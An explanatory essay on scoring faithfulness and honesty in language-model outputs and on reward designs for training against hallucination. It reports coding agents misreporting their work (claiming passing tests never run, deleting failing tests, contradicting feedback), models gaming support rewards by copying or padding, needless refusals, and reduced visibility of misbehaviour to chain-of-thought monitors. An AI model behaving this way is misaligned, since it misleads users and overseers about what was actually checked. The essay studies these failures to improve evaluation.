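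The sentence "According to the source, she received the chemistry prize in 1911" makes a false claim about the source, even if an encyclopedia confirms the prize. It begins with the wording of Rashkin and colleagues' attribution test, and it fails that test. A scorer who removes those opening words and checks the rest against the world would wrongly pass it. Whether the model lied depends on its answer to a neutral question about whether the source mentions a chemistry prize. The model contradicted its own belief if it answers no, but misread the source if it answers yes.

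Suppose a model is told to use only the source and writes of Marie Curie, "She received the chemistry prize in 1911", which is true but not in the source. This breaks the instruction. It also implies that the fact came from the source, because a reader who gave that instruction will assume that every unqualified sentence does. The model asserted only a fact about Curie, but it invited that assumption by accepting the restriction and then silently ignoring it. The implication is weaker when a developer wrote the instruction and the user never saw it. The model has still broken the instruction, but the user has less reason to attribute the claim to the source, unless the product promises answers taken from her documents.

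In an open conversation with the source attached, a user might ask what else Curie won. The same sentence, given from memory, may then be exactly what the user wants. Nobody has restricted the answer to the attachment, so the sentence is legitimate background if the model's memory is reliable enough. But in the middle of a paragraph summarizing the attachment, it would look like part of the summary.

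Suppose a model writes, "The source does not say, but as far as I know she received it in 1911." The first half is a true statement about the source. The second half signals that the year comes from memory and states it less firmly. If the model has a settled belief about the year, the sentence doesn't claim any support that the model lacks. A model that gives a different year each time can't truthfully write "as far as I know".

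Some rubrics still count the fourth answer as an unsupported claim. Mohammadi's pilot, for example, counted a claim when a model admitted ignorance and then added what the answer "usually depends on". This is reasonable if the prompt forbids outside knowledge, because disclosing a breach doesn't undo it. But it would be wrong to report the share of such answers as a rate of overclaiming or dishonesty.

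| Wording | False? | Presents support it lacks? | Breaks an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to the source…" | yes, about the source | yes | if one requires accurate attribution |
| Plain, after "use only the source" | no | yes, to a reader who knows of the rule | yes |
| Plain, in open conversation | no | not usually | no |
| "The source does not say, but…" | no | no | if outside knowledge is forbidden |

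### "All tests pass"

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, and usually writes a report at the end. The log of its commands and their output is the evidence for that report. Suppose the report ends with "All tests pass" but the log contains no test run.

The sentence is literally about the code and may be true, but people take it to mean that the agent ran the tests. If a developer runs them the next day and they pass, the claim about the code was right, but the agent still implied a check it hadn't made. The agent can't rely on memory instead, because its training data doesn't contain test results for code it has just written. If it reached its conclusion by reading the code, it could use the fourth wording again and report "I expect the tests to pass, but I have not run them".

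A report can also state something that nobody observed and still not overclaim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a case where an agent reported that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. According to the log, the file was missing beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. An automated detector rejected it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. The annotators seem right, because the agent drew a routine conclusion from a command it really ran and didn't imply that it had looked. Tests are different, because people run them to avoid relying on an expected result.

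Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or clearly went beyond what the records established. The second condition can catch true claims, and they note that a gap in support doesn't show that a claim is false. A claim wasn't unfaithful just because it was untested, so "I changed the search form" could count as faithful without a test. The 37.2% may not hold for other settings, because the reports came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and one author annotated them while another checked the labels.

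Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Most of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Only 3.8% misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In a typical case, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. The agent did run the test, but the result didn't support its conclusion about the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the result of the limited test and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". Because the sample contains only problems that users noticed and agents admitted, it doesn't show how common each type is overall.

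Other studies also suggest that agents more often overstate what a real check showed than invent a check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents ran a test in 99.7% of first attempts, under a generous definition that counts even a short script with an assertion. In 61.3% of attempts, the last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. A second implementation of the same rules put this at 56.3%.

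A passing test can be weak evidence that a feature works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and hidden tests checked the result. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The log would support an agent's report that its own tests passed, but a report that the feature works would be wrong almost half the time.

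*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine unsupported reports, all claiming that the work was complete. Six came from tasks that involved creating a new agent, and in four of those the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program worked, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Such a program might well work, so the report could be true but unsupported. The other two reports contradicted feedback the agent had already seen. Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was validated and every citation resolved, one round after a judge had reported no matching citations. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record.

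### What laboratories measure

The section on deceiving users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two relevant tests. The first measures how often models give misleading reports after coding tasks, including false claims about completed actions, access to tools, and verification. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about four times GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke this behaviour and left out a standard prompt that discourages it, so the rates aren't estimates for ordinary use.

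In the second test, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Under this rule, a correct answer from memory passes if the final message mentions the broken tool and fails otherwise. So the test rewards the disclosed wording that Mohammadi's rubric counts as a claim.

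Both tests compare a message with what happened, and neither measures what the model believed, even though OpenAI calls the first one "coding deception". An agent that wrongly believes it ran its code's tests would fail the first one, and so would an agent that knows it didn't run them.

A third OpenAI measure comes closer to testing what the model believed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and an automated monitor looked for misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes there that the tests never ran and then tells the user that they passed, its report visibly contradicts its reasoning. Minor flags, which would include overclaiming success, fell from 19.5% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These flags also cover many other faults, so neither figure is a rate of overclaiming. OpenAI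 also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, which could account for some of the drop.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* describes Anthropic's measure of *input hallucinations*, which covers models that misrepresent their own context. One set of 500 prompts asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, and another 500 refer to attachments or other material that is missing. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with its command log. One of its counts includes runs where the agent says tests passed but didn't run any, whether or not they would have passed.

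| Measure | What it compares the statement with | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, most categories | answers to neutral questions | belief |
| Yang and colleagues | conversation and tool records | support |
| *AgentSWE*, claims by edited agents | logs, final state and output files | contradiction only |
| *Low-Cost Assays*, claimed tests | the command log | support |
| OpenAI, coding deception | actions, access and checks that really occurred | record of events |
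| OpenAI, broken search tool | the known failure of the tool | disclosure |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | the written chain of thought | closest to belief |
| Anthropic, input hallucinations | the tools and material in the input | supplied evidence |

### Passing one test and failing the other

The same response can pass one of these standards and fail another. In the table, a response passes the evidence-based test if the supplied source or log supports it.

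| Response | Belief-based test | Evidence-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the 1911 prize to a source-only note, and believes it | passes | fails |
| Reports "All tests pass" with no run, and consistently answers that they do | passes | fails |
| Repeats a misprint that dates the physics prize to 1905, but believes 1903 | fails | passes |
| "According to the source, the physics prize came in 1905", but believes 1903 | passes | passes |

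Whether the claim counts as dishonest depends on which question is used to measure the model's belief. A model that reports passing tests may sincerely answer yes to "Do the tests pass?" but no to "Did you run the tests?" In that case, its report implied that it had run them, which it believed to be false. A belief test can therefore catch this kind of overclaim only if it covers the check as well as the result.

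Whether the third row is dishonest depends on intent. Someone who tells a model to answer only from a passage knows that the answer may not be the model's own view, so repeating the misprint doesn't necessarily deceive them. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its examples and doesn't check for it in each response. A tester who applied MASK's comparison of statement and belief to a source-only task would label this obedient answer a lie. PFaithBench, by contrast, rewards models for repeating false answers from the context.

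Real scores can diverge in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an honesty rate of 89.1% on MASK, but Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that it gave dishonest summaries of code at a rate of 65.2%. The card's newer model had a rate of 4.6%. The two tests differ in their tasks and in the pressure they apply, so the gap between Sonnet 4.6's scores doesn't isolate the effect of the standard. The word "dishonest" also leaves it unclear which standard the second test used, because it can describe a summary that the code contradicts or one that the model knew was wrong. Still, Sonnet 4.6's MASK score would have been a poor reason to trust its account of its own code.

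A response can also mislead when the evidence supports every claim in it and the model believes them all. Suppose an agent deletes the three tests that fail, runs the rest, and reports "All tests pass". The log supports that sentence and the agent believes it, but the report omits the deleted tests. MASK deliberately excludes deception by omission, and checking each claim against the log would not reveal the omission either.

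## What does each rule reward, and how should the score be reported?

Suppose two models answer the same request from the same document. Model A makes six claims, and the document supports them all. Model B makes the same six and adds four that the document doesn't mention, three of them true and one false.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict error rate | 0 of 6, or 0% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
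| Factual error rate | 0 of 6, or 0% | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| True claims | 6 | 9 |

A has the lower error rate under both rules, by 40 points under the strict rule and by 10 under the factual one. But B makes three more true claims. The error rate doesn't reflect this, because it covers only the claims a model makes. A model that made one supported claim and stopped would also score 0%.

### What a false addition costs

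To choose between A and B, we have to weigh the true additions against the false one. Let *v* be the value of a true addition and *c* the cost of a false one. If B adds *T* true claims and *F* false ones, its answer is better than A's when

```
T·v > F·c,   that is, when   c < v·(T / F)
```

Here *T*/*F* is 3, so B is the better choice if a false addition does less than 3*v* of harm, where *v* is the good a true one does. A student collecting background for an essay might accept B's false additions, but a pharmacist who could act on a wrong dose would not.

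The same reasoning applies to a single claim. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being true raises the expected score only when *p* is above *c*/(*v* + *c*), where *v* is the reward for a true claim and *c* is the penalty for a false one. That threshold is 75% if the penalty is three times the reward, and 95% if it is nineteen times the reward.

Many of the additions counted so far would fail such a test. In the BBC summaries that Cao and colleagues labelled, 441 added entities were true and 421 were false, so the break-even penalty was 1.05*v*. When the models in PFaithBench answered without sufficient evidence, 19% to 54% of their answers were correct, depending on the model family, which puts the break-even penalty between about 0.2*v* and 1.2*v*.

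Readers may also want to check the claims that the document doesn't support. If checking each one reduces B's value by *k*, B is better only when *c* < 3*v* − 4*k*. When *k* is half of *v*, the break-even value of *c* falls from 3*v* to *v*. When *k* is three quarters of *v*, B's additions aren't worth having even if the false one does no harm. This assumes that the reader knows which four claims to check, so B would have to mark them.

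### What each rule encourages

These choices matter more when developers train on the score. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training therefore reinforces anything that raises the score, including behavior the developers didn't intend.

Under strict support, a true claim that is absent from the evidence counts against the model, so the safest answer is a short one that repeats the source. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) includes a strict judge prompt that fails a response for any unverifiable detail and contains the line "Leaving information out does not make it fail." If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with one claim passes 95% of the time and an answer with ten passes about 60% of the time. Cutting the answer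 from ten claims to one therefore raises the pass rate without making any claim more reliable.

Under factual correctness, a lucky guess scores as well as reliable recall. If a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer, guessing always raises the expected score. An outdated claim passes if the reference or the judge's knowledge is equally old. The rule also doesn't reward identifying where a claim came from, so the reader may get a true claim she can't trace.

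Separate labels avoid some of this, but only to the extent that the truth check is accurate. Take a guess that is true half the time, with *v* = 1 and *c* = 3. With a perfect check, its expected score is −1, so the model should leave it out. If the check wrongly accepts 60% of false additions, the expected score rises to +0.2, and the model scores higher on average by including the guess. Training would then favour plausible claims that the check can't refute.

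### Training on support

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support. They tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. They measured copying as the share of words that match the passages in runs of at least five words. They counted a sentence as empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

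| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

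When used alone, the support reward nearly reached its maximum, but the answers lost four fifths of their length and much of their correct content. Each penalty reduced copying but increased refusals and empty sentences.

Copying pays because a copied sentence is almost certain to have support. If a model copies a share *ρ* of its sentences, and *s_c* and *s_a* are the support rates of copied sentences and of those it writes itself, the reward is

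```
R = s_a + ρ·(s_c − s_a)
```

By RAGTruth's human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences. At those rates, a model that copied nothing would score 87.8% and one that copied everything would score 98.1%. A model could therefore gain about ten points by copying, without any improvement in the sentences it writes itself.

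Pham and colleagues' remedy credits a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it is not empty, and the passages support it. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. In tests of four models on five datasets, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by a median of 38%, and the number with support rose by a median of 46%. Human annotators also found a drop for one model on 250 questions, where the unsupported share of all sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. Two judges rated the answers about equal overall to the original model's.

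This remedy still applies strict support and gives no credit for declining. Refusals by Qwen3.5-9B fell from 4.9% to 0.2% across the five datasets. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models refused less even when the passages didn't answer the question, and that the judge preferred the original model's refusal in those cases.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a model for reusing words from relevant evidence and penalizes it for reusing words from irrelevant text. Without the penalty, the model could earn the reward by copying everything. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) reports that a length reward intended to prevent copying made no significant difference to task performance, which doesn't measure how much the models copied.

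Rewarding support did less damage when the final answer also had to be correct. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models that reason before answering. If the final answer was right, each reasoning sentence earned +1 when the context supported it and −1 when it didn't. If the answer was wrong, every sentence earned −1. The models still learned to write correct steps that added nothing, so the researchers subtracted points for steps that closely resembled earlier ones.

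For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of answers a judge found faithful rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, and F1 against the correct answers rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Removing the penalty for repeated steps lowered faithfulness by only 1.9 points and F1 by only 1.2, so padding had little effect on the final answers. When the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, faithfulness also rose, to 77.3%, but F1 fell to 38.7.

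A rule that checks only the final answer would miss unsupported reasoning behind correct answers. Nie and colleagues also found that when the untrained model answered correctly on one dataset, 21.0% of its reasoning sentences lacked support. Training cut this to 7.5%. GPT-5.2 then wrote new questions based on such unsupported steps, and the untrained model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. The researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time, so ordinary questions would give a lower rate.

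### Training on truth

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer open questions without a document. A program checked its claims by web search. If *F* of *T* claims had support on the web, the reward was *F*/(*T* + 1). Some versions of the reward added a bonus for detail, λ·log(1 + *F*), and some added 0.1 if a judge preferred the answer over the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

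| Reward | Claims with web support | Claims without | Share with support | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Truth | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Truth and preference | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The break-even formula applies to the last two rows. The final model makes 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones, so it is the better choice if the harm from an unsupported claim is less than about 2.5 times the benefit of a supported one. The formula fails for the model in the third row, which makes more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than the model in the fourth row, yet the judge preferred its answers far less often.

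The reason is that many of the model's true claims were irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then added many correct facts about immigration law. In the formula, *v* should be positive only for claims that help answer the question. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the claims or the preferences, and a claim without web support may still be true.

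Any weight on detail also sets a trade-off between detail and the rest of the score, even if nobody states it. With a detail weight of 0.1 and a natural logarithm, models A and B would score 1.052 and 1.048 before any preference bonus. Raising the weight to 0.11 would put B ahead.

A reward for completeness alone has the opposite effect from a reward for support. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models rewarded for how many points on a checklist their answers covered wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the share of comparisons won against the original model on a set of medical questions rose from 10.6% to 68.0%. The answers were also shorter, with similar coverage of the checklist.

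*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that avoided errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. It reports a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy, and says the right balance depends on the application.

### What a refusal earns

A reward for declining can reduce errors without adding any correct answers. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) gave a model +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The model could also earn up to one point for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supported, and one point for the right format. If we ignore these last two terms, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This requires *p* to be above two thirds.

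They tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| *KnowRL* | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| *KnowRL*, with −1 for refusals | 3 | 236 | 61 |

The model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and 61 more refusals. It lost no correct answers, but it had very few. It was right on only 5 of the 178 questions it still answered, so under its own reward it should have refused nearly every question. When a refusal scored −1, any chance of being right made answering worthwhile, and the model went back to guessing.

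The reward for supported facts didn't reduce wrong answers here by itself. The model answered 80.7% of the questions wrongly with that reward and the format reward, compared with 74.0% with the format reward alone. The knowledge base also limits what counts as true, because a fact gets no reward unless the retrieved part of the knowledge base supports it.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty for errors based on the model's own track record. Nie and colleagues use the same name for a separate method. Gui and colleagues' questions come with documents, some of which lack necessary evidence. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, rewarding only correct answers leads a model to never decline to answer, while penalizing only wrong answers leads it to always decline.

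If the original model was right at rate *x₀* and wrong at rate *y₀*, the reward is:

- +*y₀* for a correct answer or a justified refusal;
- 0 for a needless refusal;
- −*x₀* for a wrong answer.

For an answerable question, answering has a higher expected score than not answering when the model's confidence is above *x₀*/(*x₀* + *y₀*). Using the rates reported for the training benchmark, this threshold is 78% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama, the weaker model, may therefore guess at lower confidence, although its wrong answers harm the reader just as much.

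The method also checks whether the evidence supports each reasoning step, and strengthens only supported steps in high-scoring answers. During Qwen's training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The table compares the method's average results on three benchmarks with those from training on correct outcomes alone. The last column is the remainder after the other two.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Needless refusals |
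|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, outcomes alone | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama, *FaithRL* | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen, outcomes alone | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen, *FaithRL* | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

Llama gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Qwen's wrong answers fell by 7.1 points, but its needless refusals rose by 7.5. The error rate alone would not show this difference.

Gui and colleagues also tested the method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), which adds the average support of the reasoning steps to the answer's score. Compared with the untrained models, training with this reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 30.4% to 11.8% but raised Qwen's from 16.2% to 18.3%.

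### A scoring procedure

A useful score should let readers apply their own price to each kind of error. The steps below keep the necessary information separate.

1. State the task's rule to the model. Tell it whether it may use outside knowledge, whether it must mark such claims, and what to do when the evidence has no answer. Use the same wording for every model.

2. Split the answer into claims by a fixed method. Keep qualifiers such as "most" and "may", and keep statements about the evidence itself. Set aside greetings and offers that assert nothing.

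3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or absent, using only the evidence. The factual prompt from Valjakka and colleagues warns the judge that "Absent from reference" differs from "contradicted by reference", and a labelling prompt needs the same warning. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, let one confidently contradicted claim flag a whole response. That makes sense as an alarm, but the count of absent claims should remain visible beside it.

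4. Check whether the absent claims are true in a separate pass, and record the sources and the date. Allow a label for claims that nobody could settle. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one prompt for conflicts with known facts and another for "fabrication". The second covers both claims that no reliable source can confirm and disputed opinions stated as fact. A scorer should keep these two apart, because an unconfirmed claim may turn out to be true.

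5. Record whether the answer discloses that a claim comes from outside the evidence. A true addition with a clear disclosure can then have its own price.

6. Measure belief only if the score is supposed to say something about honesty. The neutral questions should cover any check that the model reported, as well as the result.

7. Compare the judge with hand labels in every category. If the judge is right on 45 of 50 claims in one category, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Sample the claims it called supported as well. If it calls 80 of 100 claims supported and is wrong about 5% of them, it has missed as many errors as it would invent by being wrong about 20% of the other 20.

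Model B's result would read, "Ten claims: six supported, none contradicted, three absent and true, one absent and false, none unresolved." Readers can calculate the 40% and 10% rates from these counts or apply the break-even formula. If one of the three true additions were unresolved instead, the 10% rate would become a range of 10% to 20%.

The report also needs a measure of useful content, such as the share of required points covered, and a measure of how often the model refuses needlessly. Without these, readers can't tell a careful answer from an almost empty one.

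### Which number should lead

For summaries, the strict error rate per claim should come first, split into contradicted claims, false additions and true additions, because people often read a summary instead of the document and assume that everything in the summary comes from the document. Background can help readers, as it does in the BBC journalists' introductions, so a publisher who wants it should ask for it in the prompt and report the factual rate first.

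When a model answers legal or medical questions from fixed documents, the report should lead with the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, and give the rate of needless refusals beside it. One such claim can change a decision, and the reader may need to cite its source. Copying is less of a fault here, since exact wording can matter. The main objection is that documents can be out of date, and if a law has changed, a strict score discourages the model from mentioning it. The rule could allow the model to suggest checking for a newer version, as long as it discloses that this warning doesn't come from the documents, and score such warnings separately.

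For open questions with search results, the report should give the factual error rate first, then the share of absent claims that the answer discloses. The user usually wants a correct answer and hasn't limited the model to the pages it found. A strict rate for the cited sentences would better suit a search product whose operator promises that users can check its claims. The strict rate is also safer where the truth check performs badly on hand labels.

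For agents' reports on their work, the headline score should be the share that contain at least one action, check or result the log doesn't support, because the user relies on the report to decide what she still has to test. A developer might care more about whether the software works and put the results of independent tests first, but judging the report still requires the log. The strict count should still accept routine inferences from commands that succeeded.
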